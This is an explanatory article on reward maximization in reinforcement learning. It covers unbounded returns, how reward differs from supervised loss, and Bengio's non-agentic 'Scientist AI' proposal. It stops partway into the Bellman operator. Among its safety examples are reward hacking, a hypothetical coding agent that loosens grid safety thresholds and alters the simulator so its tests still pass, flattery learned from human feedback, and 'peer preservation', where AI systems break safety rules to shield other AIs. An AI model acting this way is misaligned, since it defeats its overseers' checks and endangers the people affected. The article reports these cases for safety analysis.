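# Expected reward maximization in reinforcement learning, and why unbounded rewards matter for safety analysis

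## What reinforcement learning maximizes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using a number called the reward that scores the results of its actions. Engineers have used it for game-playing programs and robots, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training aims to produce behavior that earns the most reward on average. The design of the reward and the task determines whether that average has an upper limit, whereas the usual losses in supervised learning have a known lower limit. Safety researchers care about the upper limit because, without one, a single extreme outcome can outweigh all the others in the average.

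### Reward, return and policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the agent, and the room with its heater is the environment. At each step, the agent observes the state (the temperature) and takes an action (heater on or off). It then receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

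A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise is a policy whose probabilities are all 1 or 0. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing its parameters. Lambert's thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off more or less at random and settles on a sensible policy over many runs.

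The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Designers often shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the room is cold at the first reading and comfortable at the next two, so that the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Suppose also that in one run out of five a draught chills the room before the third reading, which cuts the return to 0.9. The expected return of this policy, the probability-weighted average over runs, is then 0.8 × 1.71 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 1.55. A policy that never switches the heater off might overheat the room by the third reading every time and earn 0.9. The first policy is better in the only sense that the objective recognizes:

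choose the policy π that maximizes J(π) = E[G]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance and the policy's own random choices can produce. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses the field's word "control" for this search and reserves "prediction" for the easier job of estimating the expected return of a policy that stays fixed.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes the objective as an instance of maximum expected utility, the decision-theory principle that an agent should take the option with the highest average utility. The objective therefore depends only on the average reward, not on how much rewards vary between runs. For example, a policy that earns 10 in every run ranks equally with one that earns 1,000 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the rest.

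### One policy-gradient update

The objective defines the best policy but supplies no method for finding it. Policy-gradient methods start from whatever policy they have and nudge its parameters, written θ, in the direction that raises expected return. The oldest of them still in common use is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It lets the policy act until the run ends and records what happened. For each action it then adds up the (discounted) rewards that followed, Gₜ, and works out which change in the parameters would have made that action more probable. Finally it moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to Gₜ. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the rule in its usual form:

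θ ← θ + α · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ in state sₜ. The symbol ∇θ marks the direction in parameter space along which the quantity after it grows fastest. (Exact differentiation of the discounted objective would put a further factor γᵗ in front of each term. Implementations commonly leave it out, and at γ = 1 it makes no difference.)

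Reward appears in this rule only as a weight. The policy and the action taken determine the direction of each term. The size of the return scales how far the parameters move along that direction, and its sign determines whether they move forwards or backwards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a return of +1 makes the chosen action more probable in that state, and a return of −1 makes it less probable.

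For example, a thermostat with one parameter, θ, might switch the heater on in a cold room with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ = 0. Starting there with α = 0.1, if the agent switches the heater on and the return that follows is 1, the rule adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to θ, and the probability of "on" rises to about 0.512. If the return is 1,000, the rule adds 50, and "on" becomes practically certain after a single sample.

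An action can become less likely even when its return is positive. Suppose "on" brings a return of 3 and "off" a return of 2. Each action gains probability when the agent samples it, but "on" gains more, and the average update to θ, before scaling by the learning rate, is 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.25 in favor of "on". Subtracting 2.5 from both returns leaves the average at 0.25 but makes individual updates vary much less. Practitioners routinely subtract a number like this, called a baseline, which is often the average reward of a batch. Lambert notes that a baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient.

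Expected return is the sum, over possible runs, of each run's probability times its return. The logarithm in the formula appears because the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. The gradient of expected return is therefore also an average over runs, with each run's return multiplying the gradient of its log-probability. That log-probability is a sum of terms for the policy's choices and terms for the environment's responses. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) credits this result with laying the foundations for almost all policy optimization in reinforcement learning.

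The calculation never differentiates the reward, so any process that returns a number can serve as a reward, including a person's rating or a pass/fail test. The update also depends only on runs the policy has produced. An ideal maximizer of expected return would weigh an enormous reward by its probability even if no run had ever reached it, but such a reward has no effect on REINFORCE until a run reaches it. A theorem about the ideal maximizer is therefore not enough to predict what happens in a training run.

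### When a return has no upper limit

A return can be unbounded because a single reward has no limit, because the run has no end, or because later rewards keep their full weight. Unlimited single rewards are enough by themselves. If a trading program's reward is its profit on each trade, and nothing caps that profit, even a one-step run has no highest possible return.

When individual rewards are bounded, the return can grow without bound only if episodes have no time limit and future rewards are not discounted. In CartPole, a standard test problem that Lambert also describes, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. A simple version gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. No reward exceeds 1, but with γ = 1 the return equals the number of steps survived, which has no upper bound unless the designer sets a time limit.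 With a limit of T steps and rewards of size at most R, the return cannot exceed R × T.

Discounting bounds the return even when the run never ends. Take rewards whose size is at most R, positive or negative. The return is then at most

R + γR + γ²R + γ³R + … = R(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its leading 1, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). The size of the return therefore cannot exceed R/(1 − γ). For R = 1, this bound is 100 when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 when γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The derivation uses both assumptions. If the rewards double at every step, for example, the sum diverges even with a discount of 0.99.

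Some researchers avoid discounting in endless tasks and maximize the average reward per step, which cannot exceed R if no single reward does. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that the objective changes because undiscounted returns over an infinite horizon are generally infinite, so the standard methods for estimating them no longer apply. Algorithms for the average-reward objective subtract the average from each reward and add up the differences.

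### Rescaling and shifting the reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so it doesn't change how the policies rank. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions*, worked answers for a reinforcement learning course, uses this to simplify the bound above: if rewards lie between 0 and R, multiplying them by (1 − γ)/R puts the value of every policy between 0 and 1 and leaves the best policy unchanged. An ideal maximizer's choice of policy therefore doesn't depend on the absolute size of the bound, and it would choose the same policy if a reward that runs from 0 to 1 were stretched to run from 0 to a million. In plain REINFORCE, however, that stretch has the same effect as making the learning rate a million times larger, which is one reason practitioners rescale and clip rewards during training.

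Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if all runs have the same length or if none of them ever ends, because every policy gains the same amount. If the agent's actions influence how long a run lasts, a positive constant favors longer runs and a negative one favors shorter runs. For example, an agent in an undiscounted task might be able to finish in one step for a reward of 5 or in three steps for a total of 6. The longer route is better, but subtracting 1 from every reward reduces the totals to 4 for the short route and 3 for the long one. Subtracting any amount greater than 0.5 per step reverses the choice.

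De Asis and colleagues state that, in general, subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it optimal to end the run as quickly as possible, and adding a large enough one makes it optimal to prolong it. To prevent this in discounted tasks, they propose treating a finished run as continuing forever in a state with zero reward, and applying the shift to those imaginary steps too. This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

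Adding a constant to every reward can also worsen a learning algorithm's performance in tasks where it doesn't change the best policy. DQN is a widely used algorithm that estimates the return of each action with a neural network. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports an earlier finding by Naik and colleagues that DQN performed poorly on two small tasks without an end when all rewards shared a common offset, and also when the discount factor was large.

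### Where the rewards of language models come from

For a thermostat or a game, the designer writes down the reward. Nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers of language models get the reward from two other sources.

The older one is a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then assigns each response a score r, and training fits the scores to the annotators' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

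probability that people prefer y to y′ = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The probability on the left stays between 0 and 1, but the scores can be any real number. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines the reward model as a function into the real numbers. In the standard design that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes, a single added linear layer turns the network's internal features into the score, and a linear layer has no built-in maximum. The fitting procedure does not impose one either, because the training loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap between two scores widens. A gap of 2 corresponds to a preference of about 88 percent, and a gap of 10 to about 99.995 percent. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so a score of zero has no particular meaning.

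Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model, now the policy, to produce responses with high scores. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. RLHF treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, which receives one score. According to Lambert, implementations usually set γ = 1. This is harmless when a run consists of one response, because the return is then just that score, and any lack of a bound comes from the reward model. In tasks with many turns, the return can again depend on the length of the run.

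Verifiable rewards, the newer source, replace the reward model with a program that checks a mathematics answer against the known solution or runs generated code against tests. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed, which still cannot exceed 1. When each response earns a reward of 0 or 1, the expected return is the probability of passing the check.

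*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents the switch to verification as an attempt to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy gets high reward in ways that do not serve the designers' aim. Verification suits only tasks that a program can easily check, such as some mathematics and code.

Current training therefore mixes the two. Lambert writes that the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, has a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and later a final stage that combines verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. He adds that the developers of the most complex models no longer release full details, so statements about usual practice rely on open recipes like this one. When a developer adds a reward-model score to a verifiable reward, the sum has no built-in limit either, even if the check behind the verifiable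 reward is strict.

Some learned rewards have an upper limit. An outcome reward model, which Lambert also covers, estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

### "Effectively unbounded" rewards

Every reward in a real computer is bounded. The largest finite number in the common 32-bit floating-point format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so any fixed reward model has a highest score among them. The bound R/(1 − γ) then holds with a finite R.

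Such a bound may not rule out any case that matters in practice. Suppose ordinary responses score between −5 and 5, and one response in a million scores a billion. That response adds 1,000 to the average, which is a hundred times the ordinary range. Doubling its frequency would raise the average more than any improvement in the other 999,999 responses could. A reward is effectively unbounded when its range is finite but so large that rare extreme values can determine the average. With a reward of 0 or 1, by contrast, an outcome with a probability of one in a million can change the average by at most one millionth.

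Whether the term applies depends on how large the range of the reward, weighted by the probability of the extremes, is compared with the ordinary differences between policies. It applies to returns as well as to single rewards. For example, if an agent receives at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.999999, its return is bounded by a million. A small chance of a very long run with high rewards can then dominate its expected return, even though no single reward is large.

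## How maximizing reward differs from minimizing a loss

Changing the sign of an objective turns maximization into minimization, so the policy that maximizes J(π) also minimizes −J(π). Standard software for training neural networks minimizes its objective, so programmers who implement REINFORCE negate J(π) and call the result the loss. The same change turns a loss into a reward. If a weather model's reward were the negative of its forecasting error, its highest possible reward would be zero.

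The main differences come from the objectives that people usually choose. A typical supervised loss is an average over a fixed data set. It has a lower bound that the designer knows in advance, and it is lowest when the model's output matches a target. A typical reward is a score to increase, possibly without an upper bound, and the policy's behavior determines which data it learns from.

### Cross-entropy and its floor

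A supervised learner receives examples together with the right answers. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the text itself supplies the answer. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For one example it is

loss = −log q

where q is the probability that the model gave to the answer that actually occurred. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The loss is 0 for q = 1, about 0.69 for q = 0.5 and about 4.6 for q = 0.01. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the loss cannot fall below zero.

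Often the same situation can have several outcomes. If they occur with frequencies pᵢ and the model predicts qᵢ, the average loss is

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term on the right is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when q equals p and positive for every other prediction. The lowest possible average loss is therefore the entropy, and only the prediction q = p reaches it.

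Nobody knows the exact entropy of English text, so developers cannot tell how far a language model is from its best possible loss. But the loss cannot go below zero, so a model with a loss of 2 nats per token can improve by at most 2 nats. If a return has no upper bound, there is no such limit on how much it can improve.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit. A model that gives an outcome a probability of one in a million incurs a loss of 13.8 nats each time that outcome occurs, and if it occurs in a tenth of cases, this adds 1.38 nats to the average. Extreme values can thus dominate the average loss too, but they discourage overconfidence, because the model does best by keeping some probability on everything that might happen. An extreme positive reward instead shifts the policy's probability towards whatever produces it.

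### The same outcomes under two objectives

Suppose each round has one of three outcomes, A, B or C, with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and nothing the machine does can change these frequencies. A predictor trained with cross-entropy reaches its lowest average loss, about 0.80 nats, by assigning the outcomes exactly these probabilities. Its average loss rises to 1.10 nats if it assigns each outcome a probability of one third, and to 1.40 nats if it overconfidently assigns 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

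Now let a policy guess A, B or C with probabilities q_A, q_B and q_C, and pay it 1 for each correct guess. Its expected reward is

J = 0.7 q_A + 0.2 q_B + 0.1 q_C

Moving probability from B or C to A always raises this sum, so the best policy guesses A every time and earns 0.7. A policy that guessed in proportion to the frequencies would earn only 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

If the reward for a correct guess of C is 1,000, the last term becomes 100 q_C, and the best policy always guesses C. This policy is wrong nine times out of ten and has an average reward of 100. The best policy switches from A to C once the reward for C exceeds 7, because 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, which is the average reward for always guessing A.

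| Probabilities on A, B, C | Cross-entropy (nats) | Expected reward, every correct guess pays 1 | Expected reward, C pays 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 10.53 |
| one third each | 1.10 | 0.33 | 33.63 |
| always A | infinite | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| always C | infinite | 0.10 | 100 |

The predictor's output shows how often each outcome occurs, while the policy's guesses depend on both how often an outcome occurs and how large its reward is. The policy would also guess C every time if C had a reward of 1 and occurred in 90 percent of rounds, so an observer who sees only the guesses cannot tell the two cases apart.

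A designer can also make a loss favor some outcomes by giving them more weight. If errors on C count double, the best prediction is proportional to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, so the model gives C a probability of 18 percent even though it happens 10 percent of the time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses such a case to explain goal-directedness, which it defines as a preference for one outcome in the environment over another, all else being equal. According to the paper, a classifier trained on plain log-likelihood (cross-entropy with the sign reversed) is not goal-directed, but one that artificially puts twice as much weight on one class is.

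Reinforcement learning can also spread probability over several options. Bengio and colleagues contrast reward maximization, where the learner can settle on any one locally best policy, with reward matching, where it tries to find all the ways of getting a high reward. In one form of matching, the learner samples options in proportion to their reward. Using the expected payments above, it guesses A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when every correct guess pays 1. A large enough reward still gives one option almost all of the probability. When a correct guess of C pays 1,000, the learner guesses C 99.1 percent of the time.

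### Fixed data and data from the policy

Changing a predictor's parameters changes its predictions and leaves the examples as they were. Changing a policy's parameters also changes which situations it will meet. The difference is visible in the update rule. For a model that imitates recorded actions, a gradient step on cross-entropy is

θ ← θ + α · Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

where the states and actions come from the recording. This is REINFORCE with every return set to 1 and someone else's actions in place of the policy's own.

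Bengio and colleagues note that, in practice, a reward-maximizing agent changes the world to increase its reward, whereas a model that fits a static data set improves its objective only by changing its own parameters. For example, a program that predicts a room's temperature from old records can lower its loss only by predicting better. A thermostat agent earns reward by changing the temperature, and it can also do so by warming the sensor if its actions allow that.

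The boundary is not strict. In offline reinforcement learning, engineers train a policy on a fixed log of earlier runs. Conversely, a company that retrains a recommendation model every week on its users' clicks is doing supervised learning on data that last week's model helped produce.

### Losses without a reachable floor, and rewards with a ceiling

Some common losses have no floor at all. A model that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, often outputs the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). If the true value is y, its negative log-likelihood is

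loss = log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π

When the model fits a training example exactly, the middle term vanishes, and the loss falls without limit as σ shrinks. It is 0.92 at σ = 1 and −5.99 at σ = 0.001, and every further tenfold reduction of σ subtracts another 2.30. This is possible because the height of a probability curve, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. If the model can choose a separate σ for each input, one perfectly fitted example can send the average loss over the whole data set to minus infinity. Practitioners commonly set a minimum value for σ. Without one, the model would do very badly on new data, because an error of 0.1 at σ = 0.001 makes the middle term 5,000.

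Other losses have a lower bound that training approaches but never reaches. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that some linear rule can classify perfectly. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the classifier's score in favor of the right class. The loss is about 0.31 at u = 1, 0.13 at u = 2 and 0.00005 at u = 10. Doubling all the weights doubles u, so once every example is classified correctly, scaling up the weights always reduces the loss. They proved that, with a small enough step size, gradient descent drives the loss to zero and the length of the weight vector to infinity, and that no finite weights reach zero loss. The weights grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, while the loss falls roughly as one over that number. The direction of the weight vector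 converges to that of the classifier that separates the classes with the widest margin. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theory of deep learning published in 2026, treats the limiting direction as the meaningful solution in such problems because no finite minimizer exists.

The result is relevant to reward models because the Bradley–Terry loss is the same function, with u equal to the gap between the two responses' scores. If training adjusts only a reward model's final linear layer, and that layer can rank every pair in the annotators' data correctly, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses then grow for as long as training continues, though developers stop long before the scores become enormous.

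Many rewards have a known maximum. If a model earns a reward of 1 for each test it passes, and it passes 95 percent of them, its average reward can rise by at most 0.05. The contrast between loss and reward therefore describes typical objectives, and calling an objective a loss or a reward does not determine whether it is bounded.

### Regret

Theorists often restate reward maximization as a minimization with a floor. They define the regret of a policy as its shortfall from the best achievable expected return:

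regret(π) = J* − J(π), where J* is the highest expected return of any policy

Regret is never negative, and it is zero for an optimal policy. (Many papers define regret as the total shortfall over all the rounds of learning.) In the guessing game where every correct answer earns a reward of 1, J* is 0.7, so the policy that matches the frequencies has a regret of 0.16.

That calculation required the frequencies and payments. A learning program usually does not have them, so J* is unknown. Suppose C pays 1,000 and a policy has settled on always guessing A. It earns 0.7 per round, and its records contain only rewards of zero and one. Its regret is 99.3 per round, but because it never guesses C, its data would look the same if its regret were zero.

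An engineer therefore cannot use the floor of zero to decide when to stop training. In practice, people watch the average return and stop when it levels off or when the computing budget runs out. A plateau shows that the method has stopped finding improvements, but better policies may still exist. If the return has a known upper limit, the regret is at most the gap between that limit and the current return. If expected returns have no finite upper limit, every policy with a finite expected return has infinite regret, so regret no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

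The predictor's counterpart to regret is the KL divergence, the gap between its loss and the entropy. This gap is also unknown for real text, but it cannot be larger than the loss, which developers can measure.

### Scoring actions and scoring outcomes

Safety researchers use these differences to argue that some training objectives are less dangerous than others. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use terms from moral philosophy to distinguish two kinds of objective. A consequentialist objective evaluates an agent by the outcomes it brings about. A deontological objective evaluates the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. In their formal model, reward depends only on the outcome, so two policies that lead to the same outcome receive the same reward.

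This makes consequentialist objectives useful. As Marklund and colleagues point out, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The same freedom admits harmful methods. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and receives reward for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the system triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the grid runs a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. (They go on to prove, under stated conditions, that a sufficiently capable maximizer of almost any such objective causes a catastrophe.)

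A model could instead be trained with cross-entropy on the changes that the grid's engineers made. Its loss is lowest when it proposes each change as often as the engineers did. If they almost never loosened a threshold, giving that change a high probability raises the loss, regardless of its effect on outages. This protection extends only as far as the examples, because a low loss on past changes guarantees nothing about what the model will propose when the grid enters a state that no engineer has faced.

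The argument also applies to bounded rewards. A reward of 1 for passing the simulation tests is bounded, but it does not specify how the agent should pass them. Some uses of reinforcement learning are not consequentialist, since a designer can reward an agent for choosing the action that an expert would choose.

Human feedback is harder to classify as a reward for actions or for outcomes. An annotator who compares two responses seems to be judging actions, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on these comparisons rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluator's preferences. If the annotator's approval counts as the outcome, the objective allows the model to gain it through flattery.

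### The case for non-agentic predictors

In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors build on this line of thought to propose a different kind of AI. They describe an agent as having three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to it) and goal-directedness. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the main risks of loss of control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, have few affordances and avoid goal-directedness. One component would generate theories that explain the data, and another would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is true.

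The design's training objective depends on a static data set and a prior (a weighting of theories by their simplicity), with no feedback from the world. Each well-posed question has one correct probability given those data. In the A/B/C example, a predictor that reported 0.3 for C to influence someone would have a higher loss than one that reported 0.1. Bengio and colleagues infer that more computing power should bring such a system closer to its unique solution and make it safer, whereas an agent that is better at maximizing a flawed reward is more likely to exploit the flaw.

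They also point out that uniqueness fails when a question assumes something impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio, which in this case is 0/0, so any answer satisfies the training objective. Questions must therefore be consistent for the answer to be unique.

Predictions that influence what they predict raise a more serious difficulty. Suppose a forecaster has to publish the probability of a run on a bank. Publishing 0.9 might frighten depositors enough to make the probability 0.9, while publishing 0.05 might calm them enough to make it 0.05. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to publish. A predictor trained for long-term accuracy would also have an incentive to make the world more predictable.

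Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) respond with a requirement called consequence invariance in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, which is building the system. Under this requirement, no training update may depend on how good or bad a prediction's downstream effects were. According to *AI Safety*, a paper published in September 2026, the predictor can therefore forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change does not improve its training objective. To deal with the bank-run problem, Fornasiere and colleagues would train only on hypothetical questions of the form "if the published answer were 0.9, how likely would the event be?" They acknowledge that evaluating the answers to such questions accurately is an open problem.

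The June 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds a theorem that, under its assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a predictor that causes serious harm when a safety filter checks its outputs. The reasoning is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that such patterns are rare among randomly initialized networks, and that no training signal selects for them. The result depends heavily on the claim that such patterns are rare, which the paper supports by argument. The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor.

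### Copied goals and the limits of imitation

A model that imitates people can behave as if it had goals even without a reward. Bengio and colleagues raise this as a problem with ordinary language models. They argue that people pursue goals when they write, so a model that continues their text well will sometimes infer what a certain kind of person would want and produce words that serve that goal. It can pick up behaviors such as deception and self-preservation this way. *AI Safety* suggests that this might explain "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems even though doing so doesn't help with the user's task.

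The source of the examples matters for the same reason. If the examples in the guessing game come from an agent that always guesses C because C gives a reward of 1,000, the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy also always guesses C. A model that imitates a reward-maximizing agent reproduces the agent's strategies without receiving a reward.

The proposed remedy is to convert most statements in the data, before training, into records of who made them and when. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a particular source wrote it. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a thousand repetitions would then teach the model about the people who write such things, without making it more likely to assert the claim. The June 2026 paper specifies what this conversion must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

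Another objection is that an imitator cannot easily outperform the examples it learns from. If one engineer in ten solves a certain problem, a perfect imitator solves it in about one attempt in ten. Marklund and colleagues argue that doing what humans do not know how to do relies on consequentialist objectives. Sampling 50 attempts and keeping one that passes a test raises the chance of success to 99.5 percent if the attempts are independent. But this selects attempts by outcome, so it favors any method that passes the test.

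Bengio and colleagues doubt that imitation would keep a system at human level. A language model learns from almost all written text rather than from one person, can use fast search and other software tools, and can run as many copies that exchange information quickly. This makes imitation more useful than the objection implies, but it also removes a reason to think it safe, because a system with copied human goals could have superhuman abilities.

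Introducing a podcast interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin reports critics' arguments that Bengio's proposal would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter. For a long time, the simplest objection was that customers want agents. Wiblin says Bengio now believes that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

Such an agent needs a rule for choosing actions. The designers would write this rule into the surrounding software, along with limits on predicted harm. If the rule is to take the action with the highest expected payoff, the system is maximizing again. A perfectly calibrated predictor gives C a probability of 0.1, and software that multiplies this by a payment of 1,000 will choose C every time unless a limit rules it out.

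## What fails in the mathematics when returns have no bound

Ranking policies by expected return requires each policy's expected return to be a finite number, and picking the best policy requires one of those numbers to be the highest. When returns have no upper limit, either condition can fail. The standard proofs that learning algorithms converge and the usual calculations of how many test runs an engineer needs can then fail too.

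### Endless runs

Suppose a thermostat runs forever and earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for every comfortable reading. One policy keeps the room comfortable at every reading, and another does so at one reading in ten. After 1,000 readings, the first has earned 1,000 and the second 100. Over an endless run, both returns are infinite, so the objective ranks the two policies equally.

With negative rewards, the total may not exist at all. If the rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, use the standard definition, which adds up the positive and the negative rewards separately. The expected total exists only if at least one of the two sums is finite. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical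 model of a reinforcement learning task.)

Leaving out policies whose expected return does not exist seems to rank every remaining policy above them, no matter how bad the remaining policy is. Ferguson and Klass point this out in their study of when to stop a sequence of costly observations. They ask what guaranteed sum a person would prefer to a payoff drawn from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. They suggest that answering this seems to require extending standard utility theory.

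Discounting keeps the total finite when rewards are bounded. It has the same effect on the expected return as ending the run at random with probability 1 − γ after each step, so that the average run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps. Feinberg and Piunovskiy assume more generally that the expected length of a run is at most some number L, whatever the agent does. If rewards have size at most R, no expected return can exceed R × L.

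Discounting gives distant events very little weight. With γ = 0.99, a loss of a million that occurs 2,000 steps from now lowers the return by about 0.002. An agent that maximizes this return would accept the loss in exchange for an immediate gain of 0.01.

Maximizing the average reward per step distinguishes the two thermostat policies, which average 1 and 0.1, but no finite number of steps affects the average. A policy that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step from then on has the same average as a policy that earns 1 per step from the start. A single catastrophe also leaves the average unchanged if rewards later recover.

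Average reward also can't always be treated as the limit of discounting as γ approaches 1. For tasks with finitely many states, a policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1 also has the best average. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, constructed a task with infinitely many states and bounded rewards in which this fails.

### A stopping problem with no best policy

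Discounting does not guarantee a finite optimum if single rewards can grow. Suppose an agent can wait or stop at each step t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Waiting earns nothing, and stopping at step t pays 2ᵗ and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, stopping at step t is worth

0.9ᵗ × 2ᵗ = 1.8ᵗ

If stopping at step n is worth 1.8^n, it is worth 1.8 at step 1, about 357 at step 10 and about 127,000 at step 20. Stopping one step later is always worth 80 percent more, so no stopping time is best. An agent that compares stopping now with waiting one more step will correctly choose to wait every time. It therefore never stops and earns nothing, which is the lowest possible return.

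Randomizing doesn't produce a useful optimum. Suppose the agent stops at each step with probability 0.4. The chance that it stops at step t is 0.4 × 0.6ᵗ⁻¹, and multiplying this by 1.8ᵗ gives terms that grow by a factor of 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 per step. Their sum, the expected return, is infinite, although the average run lasts only 2.5 steps. Stopping with probability 0.3 also has an infinite expected return, so the objective cannot choose between the two. (The St. Petersburg game, a famous gamble with an infinite expected payoff, has the same structure.)

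A time limit restores a best policy, which is to wait until the last permitted step. With a limit of 20 steps, for example, the optimal agent stops at step 20. An engineer who sets the limit only to keep the mathematics finite therefore also determines the agent's best policy.

Suppose instead that stopping at step t earns 1 − 1/t, with no discount. Each stopping time is again worse than the next, and never stopping earns nothing. But all payoffs are below 1, and stopping at step 1,000 earns 0.999, so no policy can improve on that by more than 0.001. The lack of an optimal policy hardly matters here, because the agent can get as close to 1 as the designer likes. David Blackwell proved a general result of this kind for tasks in which rewards are never negative. According to Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, it gives near-optimal policies that use the same rule at every step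 when the optimal return is bounded.

A small penalty for delay restores an exact optimum in this bounded problem. If each step subtracts 0.01, the payoff becomes 1 − 1/t − 0.01t, which peaks at 0.8 when t = 10. Discounting with γ = 0.9 instead makes t = 4 optimal. The same 0.01 penalty does not create an optimum when the payoff doubles at every step. *Undiscounted optimal stopping with unbounded rewards* (2016) proves that a mild penalty for delay can be enough even when payoffs are unbounded, but the proof assumes that the underlying process settles into a stable long-run pattern, which a doubling payoff never does.

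There may also be no best policy when the goal is to maximize the average reward. Suppose that stopping at step t locks in a reward of 1 − 1/t at every later step. The average reward is 1 − 1/t, so stopping later always gives a higher average and no stopping time is best. *Countable state Markovian decision processes under the Doeblin conditions* cites general results showing that, in the tasks it considers, a best policy exists for each discount rate but may not exist for the average reward.

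### The Bellman operator

Learning algorithms rarely compare whole policies one by one. Many of them estimate the value V(s) of each state s, meaning the expected return from that state onwards, and improve the estimate by looking one step ahead. The Bellman operator, T, performs this improvement. Given any guess V, it produces a new guess

(TV)(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

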